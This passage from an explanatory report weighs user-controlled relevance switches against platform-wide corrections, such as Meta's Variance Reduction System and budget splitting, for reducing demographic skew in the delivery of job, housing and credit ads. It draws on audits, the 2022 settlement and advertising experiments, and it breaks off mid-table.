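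The same work gives a reason not to turn relevance off for everyone. Suppose there are ten job ads, each the favourite of a different tenth of a group of equally qualified people. Individual fairness requires the same probabilities for everyone, so on average people see their favourite one time in ten. The preference-informed rule allows everyone to see their favourite every time. Kim and colleagues prove that total benefit can differ by a factor as large as the number of possible outcomes, which is ten in this example, though this is the worst case. The preference-informed rule also does not guarantee anyone a good ad. It is met even if all the ads on offer are worthless to the people who see them, because nobody then envies anybody else.

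A switch alone would not satisfy the definition. Suppose relevance is off by default, and two equally qualified users, A and B, each see a job ad one time in ten. A turns relevance on and now sees the ad every time. B wants the job just as much but leaves the setting alone. B would prefer A's outcome, so the definition is not met. If the models score B low, turning relevance on might make B see the ad even less often.

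If relevance is off by default, everyone starts with the same unranked treatment, and only users who choose to turn relevance on give that up. They are choosing how ads are selected, though, without being able to see which ads they will lose, and their choice justifies the result only to the extent that they understand this. If relevance is on by default, a user who has never touched the setting has made no choice, so the platform can hardly defend the ranking as what that user wanted.

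### Doing without labels for race and sex

A system that evens out an ad's audience needs demographic data about the people in it. For its VRS, Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race from surname and ZIP code, assigning a race when its estimated probability passes 50%. A switch doesn't need this data, because it does not compare groups.

Letting users switch relevance off would also cover people whom the labels leave out. Google sorts users into male, female and "unknown", and advertisers cannot target the unknown group directly. Corpus and Koenecke point out that people without a label are more likely to be poor, because they leave less of a trail online, or to be non-binary. Meta's measure of an ad's balance by sex also excludes impressions shown to users of unknown gender. Ebadolahi adds that the VRS does not address discrimination by disability, national origin or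 a combination of characteristics, such as discrimination against Black women. When a platform stops predicting responses to job ads, the change applies to all these people, including members of groups that nobody has thought to measure.

Corpus and Koenecke also object to the labels in principle, because a platform that infers people's gender from their browsing takes away their control over how it classifies them. They still used Google's labels because they had no other practical way to find and reduce the skew in their partner agency's campaign. Supporters of the switch would face the same difficulty when testing it. A platform could run the switch without knowing anyone's race, but someone would have to know or estimate the race of at least a sample of users to find out whether it had evened out the audience for job ads. Without that check, a skew caused by competing bids could persist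 unnoticed.

### A design for job ads

The fullest sketch of user-controlled delivery for high-stakes ads predates the 2025 proposal by four years. It came from a two-week online clinic on job ads that the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, in Berlin, held for twelve fellows in February 2021. Imana was one of the four who wrote the guidelines on delivery, which appear in the collection by Eren and colleagues.

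Under this design, new users see only non-personalised ads. Early on, the platform asks which kinds of ad they want and whether to record those preferences. A setting from 0 to 100 controls how much the preferences count. At 0 the platform picks ads at random, and at 100 it tailors them closely. More detailed settings let users weight each piece of information. The platform regularly reminds users that these controls exist, and a menu on each ad explains why the ad appeared and lets them change the preference behind it. Users can also delete their activity history.

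The fellows also redefined relevance. A job seeker could let the platform use their education and professional qualifications, and the relevance score would then estimate how likely they were to qualify for the job. The platform would no longer consider which companies they follow or whom they know without their consent. It would not use the behaviour of "similar" users at all, a practice the fellows blamed for spreading stereotypes.

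The 2025 proposal does not specify what should replace the predicted click, and a score based on qualifications is one answer. Such a score could still skew the audience, because more men than women hold certain licences and degrees. But that skew would be easier to defend than one based on past clicks, because an employer has a legitimate interest in qualifications.

The ban on using other people's data would be hard to follow. A machine-learning model estimates one person's chances from the records of many others, so a platform that took the ban literally would have to use simple rules, such as matching the licences listed in a profile with those named in the ad. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict, and elsewhere they suggest using people's feedback on ads to train better models. The fellows did not build or test the design.

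### Control over ads and access to jobs

The 2025 proposal places the switch within a wider effort to build human values into recommender systems, the software that selects what people see online. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) includes control among those values. In the paper's sense, users have control when they can choose what they see and "the type and degree of personalization (if any)", and can understand how the system makes its selection. A relevance switch fits the part about personalization almost exactly.

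Stray and colleagues distinguish control from agency, by which they mean control over the rest of one's life. One of their examples of agency is a system that directs people to job opportunities. A switch that works as described gives its user more control, but it adds to the user's agency only if the user then comes across better jobs, and a random selection of vacancies might not achieve that. Stray and colleagues also warn that people can feel in control when they aren't, and the reverse. Some controls please people without changing anything, and people may not notice large effects from controls that work. A job seeker who turned relevance off would have trouble telling which kind they had, since they would not know what they had been missing before.

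The proposal also cites a 2020 report by a Stanford working group. The report's best-known idea is to let outside firms do the ranking. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal Middleware Could Give Consumers Choices Over What They See Online*, competing "middleware" companies would let people tailor their search results and social media feeds to their own preferences. The group was worried about platforms' power over political debate, but the idea also applies to job ads. A public employment service or a trade union could rank vacancies for people who trusted it more than they trusted Meta.

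Moving the ranking to an outside service would not by itself produce a better measure of what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a well-meaning browser plug-in that reorders a feed according to a user's activity. Without other information, it too has to favour whatever gets the most engagement. An employment service would do better only if it knew something the platform did not, such as what kind of work the person had asked for. *The Future of Platform Power: Making Middleware Work*, a sympathetic reply to the Stanford idea, also raises the question of who would bear the enormous cost of curating content. This question is more pressing for ads, because the outside service would be overriding the auction that earns the platform its money.

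Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman's *Forgetful Advertising* (2022) proposes that ad systems store no data on people's behaviour. Such a system could still use a person's location, the page they are reading and what they are currently looking for, so someone searching for warehouse work could still see the warehouse job. If the law defined switching relevance off as turning off predictions based on past behaviour, this kind of relevance would remain. It would help people who are actively searching more than those who would consider a move only if the right ad came along.

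### Turning relevance off does not say what the user wants

If a person desperate for warehouse work and a person happily employed as a nurse both turned relevance off, the platform would treat them alike. Both might get ads for jobs at the other end of the country or jobs they are not qualified to do. Stray and colleagues raise the general problem when they ask what recommender systems should optimise for, if not engagement, and turning relevance off does not answer that question.

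One reply is that people can reasonably reject a bad guess without having a better one to offer. When missing a useful ad does much more harm than seeing a useless one, a user may be better off with an equal chance of seeing each job ad than with a model that rates them a poor match. That depends on how often the model is wrong about people like them, which outside audits have not been able to measure.

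A more satisfying reply is to ask people, as Upturn recommends. Asking whether someone is looking for work, what kind, and how far they would travel would cover much of what matters. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) offers a way to act on the answers. As Kim and colleagues describe the rule, each person picks the kinds of ad they want, and the system guarantees them at least as good a chance as anyone else of seeing one of those ads. Someone who picked jobs could not lose out on job ads because of a low predicted click rate. The rule ignores qualifications, so it would give C, who has no forklift licence, the same claim to job ads as A.

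Kleinberg and colleagues note that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than records of behaviour, and they suggest using surveys mainly to find out when behaviour is a good guide. A platform could do this for job ads by comparing its relevance scores with the interests people report. If women who say they want warehouse work get lower scores than men who say the same, the scores reflect something other than interest in the work.

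The effect would depend largely on how a platform used the answers. It could add "looking for work" to the inputs of its existing models, but the answer would be one input alongside thousands of past clicks and might hardly affect who sees the job ad. Letting the user also turn off click prediction would prevent those clicks from outweighing the answer.

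## The case for correcting delivery for everyone

A setting that gives users control over relevance ranking helps only the people who use it. Someone who was never shown a job ad has no reason to look for a setting that might have brought it to them. Few people would accept an estate agent who showed Black clients fewer flats unless they filled in a form requesting equal treatment. Supporters of correcting delivery for everyone conclude that the platform should be responsible for equal access to housing, job and credit ads.

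In the warehouse example, the ad reached 300 of 500 eligible men and 100 of 500 eligible women. If one woman in ten turned relevance ranking off and became as likely as men to see the ad, it would reach 120 women instead of 100, and men would still be 71% of its audience.

A correction can also address skew that predictions don't cause. If women miss a job ad because retailers outbid the employer for their attention, turning off relevance ranking won't help them. A platform required to even out the audience must also offset the retailers' bids.

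The public may support this approach. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), cites research suggesting that people broadly favour putting fairness ahead of efficiency when platforms deliver ads.

### The 2022 settlement

The main attempt at such a correction came out of a lawsuit over housing ads that the U.S. Department of Justice filed against Meta in June 2022. The department announced a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters (2022), but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, the most the law allowed.

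The changes to Meta's ad system mattered more than the penalty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, the complaint covered delivery as well as targeting. It alleged that Meta's algorithms choose who receives housing ads partly based on characteristics that housing law protects. Under the settlement, Meta stopped using its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found people similar to an advertiser's existing contacts, for housing ads. It also agreed to build a system, which became the VRS, to reduce the disparities that personalisation causes in the delivery of these ads.

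The settlement covers only housing. Meta chose to extend the VRS to job and credit ads, and it never had to meet the settlement's numerical targets for them.

### How the VRS measures an audience

The VRS compares the audience that sees an ad with the audience eligible to see it. Imana and colleagues set out the calculation, which starts from the ads of every kind that eligible users received on Meta in the previous thirty days:

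**Eligible ratio of a group = ad impressions that eligible users in the group received ÷ ad impressions that all eligible users received**

This ratio gives more weight to people who use Meta's apps heavily. Suppose 500 men and 500 women are eligible for an ad, and over the past month each man received 40 ads and each woman 60. The women received 30,000 of the 50,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 0.6 even though they are half of the people.

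Once the ad is running, the system calculates what share of its impressions each group has received:

**Delivery ratio of a group = the ad's impressions in the group ÷ all the ad's impressions**

It then adds up the gaps between the two ratios and halves the total. The settlement calls the result "variance", although it is not the variance of statistics textbooks:

**Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

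The system calculates variance once for men and women and once for four racial groups. An ad might have these ratios by race:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Delivery ratio | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.30, so the variance is half that, or 15%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 15% of the ad's impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users.

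Because Meta estimates race from surname and ZIP code, an ad's delivery can look more balanced than it is. In the earlier example of an audit using inferred race, a real skew of 6.5 percentage points appeared as 2.4. With errors like those, an ad could pass a 5% limit that it would fail if Meta knew everyone's race.

Meta also estimates the eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users. To protect users' privacy, it adds random noise to its counts of who saw an ad, but it has not disclosed how much. Imana and colleagues doubt that the noise protects privacy much, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can use the same public method to estimate their race.

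### How the VRS changes the bid

When an ad's variance is too high, the VRS applies a multiplier to the bid that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. A machine-learning model determines whether to raise or lower the bid for each potential viewer, and Meta trained it to select the direction most likely to reduce the variance. The model uses a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance measurement, but does not receive the person's sex or race.

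In the auction example from the start, Meta bid $5 per click for the warehouse job ad, and the rival product ad had a total value of 0.08. User A saw the job ad and user B did not. The VRS could treat them alike in two ways (the multipliers here are invented):

| | Predicted click rate | Multiplier | Total value of the job ad | Ad the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the bid for B | 1% | 1.5 | 7.50 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.085 | Job |
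| Lower the bid for A | 2% | 0.6 | 3.00 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07 | Product |

Meta can remove the difference between A and B either by raising the bid for B, so that both users see the job ad, or by lowering the bid for A, so that neither does. The variance formula gives the same result for a larger audience and a smaller one with the same make-up.

The multiplier can also reduce skew that arises before the auction. If the shortlist has left out many women, the VRS can still raise women's share of the audience by bidding more for those who remain. The employer doesn't see this adjustment because Meta reports neither the multiplier nor its effect on costs.

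### The targets and the outside reviewer

The settlement does not require every housing ad to have a balanced audience. In January 2023, Meta and the Department of Justice agreed on the share of housing ads that must stay within each variance limit over a four-month reporting period:

| Variance limit | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
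| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

If women account for half of an ad's eligible impressions, the ad can deliver 40% of its impressions to women and still be within the 10% limit. Kristen Clarke, then head of the U.S. Department of Justice's Civil Rights Division, said when announcing the targets that her department would make sure the system "addresses and eliminates discriminatory delivery of advertisements". The targets are more modest, since they allow almost a fifth of the larger ads to exceed even the looser limit for race.

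The consultancy Guidehouse checks whether Meta meets the targets. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the U.S. Department of Justice had to consent to the choice. Every four months, Meta sends Guidehouse a table with each ad's eligible impressions, actual impressions and variance. Guidehouse recalculates the variances and compares them with the targets. The department lists five Guidehouse reports, from June 2023 to October 2024.

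This would catch an arithmetic mistake but probably not a mistake in the underlying counts. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no test ads and receives no information about costs. They suggest letting reviewers run their own ads and see the outputs of the algorithms that determine an ad's total value, with safeguards for privacy.

Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether anyone extended it or whether Meta has kept the VRS running since. A study of Google ads that Corpus and Koenecke presented at a conference that week describes the VRS as in use, but they wrote it before the deadline. If the obligation has lapsed, correcting the delivery of housing ads is now voluntary for Meta, as it always has been for job and credit ads.

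### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS from outside by running each ad twice, once with the housing label, which turns the VRS on, and once without it. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad for skew by sex and by race on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. Every ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received at least 1,100 impressions.

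The VRS did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance exceeded 10% without the VRS and was below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5%. Delivery was less skewed by sex, with variance below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without the VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the ads that had run with the VRS on. This is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the system hits its target on average, but they could separately check the estimate against the makeup of their audience. They had uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters. Meta could match more of the white voters to accounts, which left an audience that was about 43% Black, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%.

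The two copies of each ad went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore have differed between them. This is unlikely to explain a change that occurred in all 18 pairs, because each test was repeated on three audiences.

The results for job and credit ads were much weaker. The researchers ran the hair product ad again on three audiences, this time with the employment or credit label:

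| Label on the ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Variance stayed above 10% with the employment and credit labels, close to its level with no label. This result comes from a single ad, so it is a poor measure of how Meta's Variance Reduction System treats job ads in general, but it suggests that Meta corrected delivery far less where no settlement required it to. Most of the audits that found skew by sex used job ads.

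Averaged over the 36 pairs, turning on the VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Both copies of each ad had the same budget, so these figures largely measure the same effect. An employer would have to spend more to reach as many people as before, or reach fewer people on the same budget.

### Impressions instead of people

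Imana and colleagues trace some of these weaknesses to the settlement. Its targets count impressions rather than people, so Meta could meet them by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women. Meta could also meet them despite the fall in reach that the researchers measured, as long as the remaining impressions had the required demographic mix. The researchers recommend measuring variance by the number of different people in each group who see an ad.

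### Room to exempt large campaigns

Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, and Meta can choose which ads to leave uncorrected.

Imana and colleagues estimated how much the choice of which ads to leave out could matter, using almost 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions. A few large campaigns accounted for most of the 1.3 billion impressions. The 81% target for race allows Meta to leave out 19% of ads. Leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of impressions from correction, compared with about 19% if the ads were chosen at random. Under the stricter 5% limit, leaving out the largest 39% of ads would exempt 90.3% of impressions.

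The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. It shows that the settlement would permit Meta to favour small campaigns, but the researchers offer no evidence that Meta has done so. Setting separate targets for small and large campaigns would remove the opportunity, and Guidehouse could check for such favouritism by comparing the sizes of ads that meet the limits with the sizes of those that do not.

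### Levelling down

The most serious criticism is that the settlement sets no minimum for the number of people an ad must reach. Meta could therefore make an audience more equal by showing the ad to fewer people in the better-served group, without showing it to anyone new. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down.

In the hair product tests, Imana and colleagues found that turning on the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six pairs. In a fifth pair, the ad reached substantially fewer people in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. These are small numbers for a single product, and missing a hair product ad does people little harm. In housing ads, the same pattern would mean that white and Black renters both heard about fewer flats.

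Baumann and his co-authors had used simulations to show why a platform might choose this outcome. In their model, the platform earns α each time someone clicks on a high-stakes ad, and the best alternative use of the slot is worth β. A user has probability p of clicking. The platform earns most if it shows the high-stakes ad only when:

**p > β / α**

If advertisers compete harder for women's attention, β is higher for women, and fewer women see the ad even if both sexes are equally likely to click.

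A small example shows what happens when the platform must then serve both groups equally. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are online, a click on a job ad earns the platform $5, and everyone has a 2% chance of clicking, so showing the ad is worth 10 cents on average. The best alternative is worth 8 cents for a man and 15 cents for a woman.

| Rule | Men who see the job ad | Women who see it | Platform's gain compared with never showing it |
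|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 100 | 0 | $2.00 |
| Equal shares of men and women | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Equal shares, and 100 impressions in total | 50 | 50 | –$1.50 |

Each man who sees the job ad earns the platform an extra 2 cents, and each woman who sees it costs the platform 5 cents. If the platform has to show the ad to one woman for every man, it loses 3 cents per pair, so it does best by showing the ad to nobody. The men then no longer see the ad, and the women are no better off than before.

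Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each repeated 30 times. When competition for women was strong enough, equal treatment left men worse off and did not help women. When the researchers then required the platform to keep total impressions constant, women gained, men lost some of their advantage, and the platform bore more of the cost. Imana and colleagues recommend a similar floor for the VRS, and suggest that Meta could also change how it prices these ads so that advertisers do not pay for the whole correction.

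The cost also depends on what the platform has to equalise. The VRS is designed to achieve statistical parity, in which equal shares of each group see the ad. Another standard, equality of opportunity, requires equal shares only among the people who would click on the ad if they saw it. In simulations where women were less likely to click and competition was the same for both sexes, statistical parity cost the platform up to 4% of its revenue from the affected slots, while equality of opportunity cost it about 0.01%.

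The cheaper standard, however, measures interest by clicks, and past clicks are a poor guide to the interests of people who have rarely seen such ads. The simulation avoids this problem because the simulated platform is given everyone's true probability of clicking. The model also leaves out the ad auction, so its percentages are not forecasts of Meta's costs.

*Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) extended this model to include whether people understand the ads they see. A loan ad full of unfamiliar terms might reach two groups equally but inform only one of them. The platform in the paper's simulations therefore counts a benefit when a viewer understands the ad, a penalty when a viewer does not, and another penalty for each person who never sees it.

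Even with these incentives, the platform under-served the group that was more expensive to reach. When competition for one group was strong, the shares of the two groups that saw the ad differed by more than 10 percentage points. Requiring equal treatment reduced the gap to nearly zero, and the platform kept 98% to 100% of its simulated benefit. That benefit is not the same as revenue because it includes the value placed on understanding. The researchers chose the values themselves because no suitable data on online ads existed. Quaresmini and colleagues, like Baumann, warn that a platform can equalize exposure by withholding an ad from every group.

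### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. An advertiser can divide the budget among demographic groups and run a separate campaign for each, instead of running one campaign and adjusting its bids. Money set aside for women then cannot go towards reaching men, however likely the men are to click.

Using the same six ads, the researchers compared a single $20 campaign with the VRS on against separate $5 campaigns aimed at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the separate campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Ads can therefore reach a more balanced audience without the fall in reach seen under the VRS.

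The researchers compared splitting with the VRS, so they did not show that it costs less than leaving delivery uncorrected. They also built their audiences from voter records that list race and sex, an advantage most advertisers lack. Meta forbids advertisers to target housing, job and credit ads by sex, so an employer could not copy the method without breaking Meta's rules. The researchers propose that Meta split the budgets itself, using the estimates of race it already makes for the VRS. Meta already divides budgets automatically for other purposes.

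An advertiser that splits its budget equally between men and women may still show its ad more often to one group. If 1,000 impressions cost $8 for men and $10 for women, spending $10 on each group buys 1,250 impressions for men and 1,000 for women. To buy equal numbers with the same $20, about 1,111 impressions each, the advertiser would have to spend about $8.89 on men and $11.11 on women, and keep adjusting the split as prices changed.

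### A state agency's attempt on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tried budget splitting in a real campaign. A US state agency was using Google search ads to promote a website offering advice and grants to people starting businesses. Women were under-represented among the state's business owners, and the agency wanted men and women to see its ads equally often. These ads fall outside the housing, employment and credit rules, so the agency could target by sex.

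It ran two campaigns, each with an average budget of $65 a day. One told Google to get as many clicks as possible, and the other to get as many "conversions" as possible, which here meant a second click on a useful link within the website. Over 31 weeks in 2024, the campaign for clicks consistently favoured men. Men also clicked more often when they saw the ads. The campaign for conversions showed no consistent skew from week to week.

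Splitting a campaign between men and women would have left out everyone whose sex Google had not inferred. Google does not let advertisers target these "unknown" users separately, but it does let them target unknown users together with one sex. The researchers therefore alternated between two arrangements for six weeks in early 2025:

- one campaign for women, and another for men and unknown users
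- one campaign for men, and another for women and unknown users

They gave half the money to the campaigns for each sex. The table shows men's share of the total for men and women, leaving out unknown users:

| Who each campaign targeted | Spending, click campaigns | Impressions, click campaigns | Impressions, conversion campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (the original campaigns) | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
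| One sex plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One sex only | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Splitting gave the agency fairly good control over its spending but much less over who saw the ads. In the click campaigns that included unknown users, men's share of impressions fell by only 0.3 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error and may be due to chance. The single-sex campaigns changed the audience more but excluded unknown users. Among the conversion campaigns, the single-sex ones turned a slight skew towards women into a larger one towards men, while those that included unknown users brought the audience close to an even split.

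Equal spending did not produce equal audiences because ads cost more to show to women. Based on the totals for the single-sex click campaigns, showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man. The difference was about 6% when the campaigns included unknown users. The agency could have compensated by moving more of the budget to women, but it kept the split even throughout.

On Google, both kinds of split cost more per impression than the original campaigns, and the single-sex version cost the most. Budget splitting may still be cheaper than the VRS on Meta. Corpus and Koenecke regard the version with unknown users as a useful compromise between cost, skew and exclusion. That seems generous for the click campaign, whose audience changed little. The old and new campaigns also ran at different times of year, so splitting may not explain all the differences between them.

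The agency also wanted its ads to reach men and women in proportion to the state's population, whereas the VRS aims to match the make-up of an ad's eligible audience on Meta. If women in a town rarely use Facebook, the VRS would count an ad that reached mostly men as balanced. Corpus and Koenecke argue that an advertiser may have good reason to prefer matching local demographics, or to care about a group the VRS does not measure, such as Spanish speakers.

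### Equal groups and individual wishes

Supporters of user control can accept the evidence that correction works and still object that it equalises delivery across groups without asking anyone what they want. Imana and colleagues, who propose improvements to the VRS, call the question of control "more fundamental" than the choice among corrections.

The VRS leaves the estimated action rate in the auction formula, so predictions still determine which members of a group see an ad. Suppose it raises Meta's bid for the warehouse job from $5 to $6 for every woman. The predicted click rate a woman needs to be shown the ad falls from 1.4% to about 1.17%. If user B is a woman with a predicted rate of 1%, she still sees the product ad, even if she badly wants the job. The women who newly see the job ad are those with predicted rates between about 1.17% and 1.4%, some of whom may be happy in their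 current jobs. The audience could become perfectly balanced by sex while B still doesn't see the job ad. It could also fail the preference-informed definition of fairness, under which B has a complaint if she would rather have had the ad that an equally qualified person saw.

Budget splitting has the same limitation. It reserves money for women, and the platform then spends that money on the women it expects to respond.

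Unlike the switch, most of these corrections also require the platform to infer people's race or sex. An advertiser that knows the race or sex of the people on its own contact list could split its budget between groups without those inferences, but few employers have such a list of everyone who might want a job.

Supporters of correction can answer that B's problem is a reason to let users turn off relevance ranking, but not a reason to stop evening out audiences. If B turned it off, a low predicted click rate would no longer keep the job ad from her, but a retailer could still outbid the employer to show her an ad. A correction that raised the employer's bid could offset that, even if B did not know about the correction.

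## The case for keeping relevance ranking on

The main argument for relevance ranking is that it can benefit both users and advertisers, and this applies to job ads as much as to ads for shoes. An ad for warehouse work is useless to a nurse who likes her job, and showing it to her wastes the employer's money. If the platform shows it to someone who wants that kind of work, both may gain. Platforms and advertisers add that ranking lets employers and landlords with small budgets reach likely applicants, and that the auction keeps misleading ads out of people's feeds.

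### Meta's position

In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a paper that mainly describes the VRS, Meta questions whether everyone should be equally likely to see every job ad. The company accepts that some ads need correction, but the paper does not discuss a user switch.

One reason to keep relevance ranking on is that people want different kinds of work. If younger people are more interested in an occupation, they will click on ads for it more often and so see more of them. Meta thinks such a difference may be reasonable, but acknowledges that unequal treatment in the past can shape people's interests. Its example is women who are less interested in physics careers because they have had fewer role models.

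The VRS does not account for differences in interest, because it compares an ad's audience with everyone eligible to see it. Meta points out that tests for discrimination in hiring account for qualifications, and tests for discrimination in lending account for applicants' finances. It asks whether tests of ads should account for interest in the same way.

Evening out one ad's audience can also push out another ad. If the platform shows user B the warehouse job, B may miss an ad for a job they would have preferred. Meta asks whether the answer changes when people state their preferences instead of leaving the platform to predict them, but leaves the question open. Upturn's proposal to ask users what they want would address it.

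Meta also distinguishes seeing an ad from getting a job or a flat, since people hear about vacancies in many other ways. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness*, Austin wrote as Meta's vice president of civil rights that the company keeps all active housing, job and credit ads from the United States, Canada and the EU in a public library. Someone who misses the warehouse ad in their feed can still find it there if they think to look.

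Defenders of ranking can also argue that the predictions for these ads don't have to use anyone's age or sex. In 2023 Meta said that its models for delivering high-stakes ads in the United States and Canada would stop using inputs based on protected characteristics that people report in their profiles. So the age data that GEM learns from may not affect job ads in those countries.

Even with those inputs removed, people's behaviour still gives clues to their age, sex and race. The VRS depends on these clues to even out audiences without being given anyone's sex or race.

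Most of Meta's points count against giving everyone equal delivery. They are weaker against an optional switch, because people who like ranked job ads could keep them. To make the case against an optional switch, a platform would have to show that the switch harms the people who use it or costs employers too much.

### What advertisers lose without personal data

The NAI, an association of advertising technology companies, argues in *Benefits of Tailored Advertising* that small firms could not reach their customers efficiently if they could match ads only to the page a person is viewing. It quotes more than 90 small businesses, who wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission that ending tailored advertising by third parties "could be devastating for many small businesses".

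The NAI has an interest in the outcome, but a large experiment supports part of its claim. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2024), Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues tested 70,909 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram for a week in autumn 2021. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time. The team studied the data that a shop's website or app sends to Meta when someone buys something. Meta uses these data to predict who else is likely to buy and shows the ad to those people. The researchers assumed that a shop without these data would ask Meta to find people likely to click instead.

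For each campaign, the researchers set aside 5% of the audience and budget and had Meta look for likely buyers. They set aside another 5% and had Meta look for likely clickers. Within each group, they withheld the ad from a random tenth of people. Comparing that tenth with the rest showed how many customers the ad had gained, excluding people who would have bought anyway.

When Meta looked for likely buyers, the median cost of an extra customer was $38.16. The median loss in effectiveness from not doing so would raise that by 31% to $49.93, so $1,000 would bring in about 20 extra customers instead of 26. About 90% of the estimated differences between the two methods favoured looking for buyers. That method also produced more long-term customers per dollar, judging by purchases six months later.

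Relevance ranking stayed on in both groups of this experiment, with Meta ranking people by a prediction, and only the predicted action differed. A shop would presumably lose more than 31% if Meta showed its ads without any prediction.

Wernerfelt and colleagues illustrate the value of prediction with a business that pays for ads to get more likes on its Facebook page, which only women like. If Meta kept showing the ad to men and women equally, the business would waste money and men would see an ad that did not interest them. Meta therefore learns to favour women. If the ad were for a job, the same process would produce the skew that audits have found, and the employer would see it as a saving.

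### Small employers and landlords

Small advertisers lost more than large ones in the experiment. However, "small" meant having spent less than the median of about $13,500 over the previous eight weeks, so the result may not apply to a landlord who spends $40 to let a flat.

Meta also advises advertisers not to optimise for purchases if they expect fewer than 50 a week, because the model may have too little data to learn from. About 63% of the campaigns fell below that number. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, but the percentage loss was similar when they were included. An employer with one vacancy may get far fewer than 50 applications a week, so the platform would have to rely mostly on what it had learned from other ads. That could still help the employer, but it could also let old patterns in who clicks on which jobs affect a new vacancy.

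Employers also gain less than shops from each extra response, because a shop can sell to every new customer but an employer with one vacancy needs only one good applicant. If $50 brought in 50 applications with ranking, a 31% rise in the cost of each would leave 38, probably still enough to fill the post. If the same $50 brought in only two suitable applicants, losing one could matter a lot. The small-business argument is therefore strongest for jobs that are hard to fill.

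More evidence comes from Apple's 2021 requirement that iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) reports that Aridor and colleagues found a 37% fall in click-through rates among firms that depended more heavily on Facebook. France's competition authority, citing the same research, put the fall in revenue for the most dependent companies at 39.4%.

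These large losses fell on small firms that relied unusually heavily on Meta. According to Moradi and colleagues, Aridor's group described the lost revenue as missed growth, not an absolute decline, and found that other firms moved their advertising elsewhere without losing revenue. An employer could move its ads to a job board, though it might pay more.

Moradi and colleagues also warn that one shop's gain from personal data may be a competitor's loss. Wernerfelt and colleagues measured what happens when a single advertiser gives up purchase data while its rivals keep theirs. A user who turned off relevance ranking would do so for every employer's ads, so no employer would gain an advantage over another with that user. Employers as a group might then lose less than the experiment suggests, but they would still lose something if the ads reached fewer people who wanted the work.

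### Whether personalised ads leave people better off

Economic theory partly supports the idea that personal data help users as well as advertisers. In a model by Bonatti, Wu and a co-author, a platform that uses its data to run advertisers' campaigns matches people to products efficiently. But this also makes prices outside the platform inefficiently high, so people are not necessarily better off.

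In *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023) had participants judge products from ads that had targeted them, competing products from an online search, and products picked at random. Jiang, in *Discussion: "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*, summarises the second of their two experiments, which covered 493 people and 2,370 products. The advertised products were worth more to participants, after subtracting the price, than the random ones, but less than the products from search. Prices in the ads averaged 25% more than those in the search results, and the ads were more likely to come from vendors with an F rating.

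The comparison with random products supports relevance ranking, since an unranked ad may be more like a random product than like a search result. But participants found the targeted products more relevant, and were keener to buy them, mainly because they had already searched for them. If job ads work the same way, ranked ads would mostly reach people who are already looking for work and might have seen the vacancy on a job board. Ranking would help people less if they had never thought of applying, though they may gain most from an unexpected ad.

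Moradi and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind this experiment, point out that the search results tended to feature better-known companies, so targeted ads may help smaller sellers whom people would not otherwise find. A small employer competing with a famous one could benefit in the same way.

Another experiment tested relevance by giving people someone else's ads. The researchers randomly paired US users of the Chrome browser, and 244 people completed the study. For a week, participants saw their usual ads. For the next week, a browser extension replaced each ad with one that their partner had received. Participants rated the ads on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral:

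| | Their own ads | Their partner's ads |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the ads | 3.89 | 2.74 |
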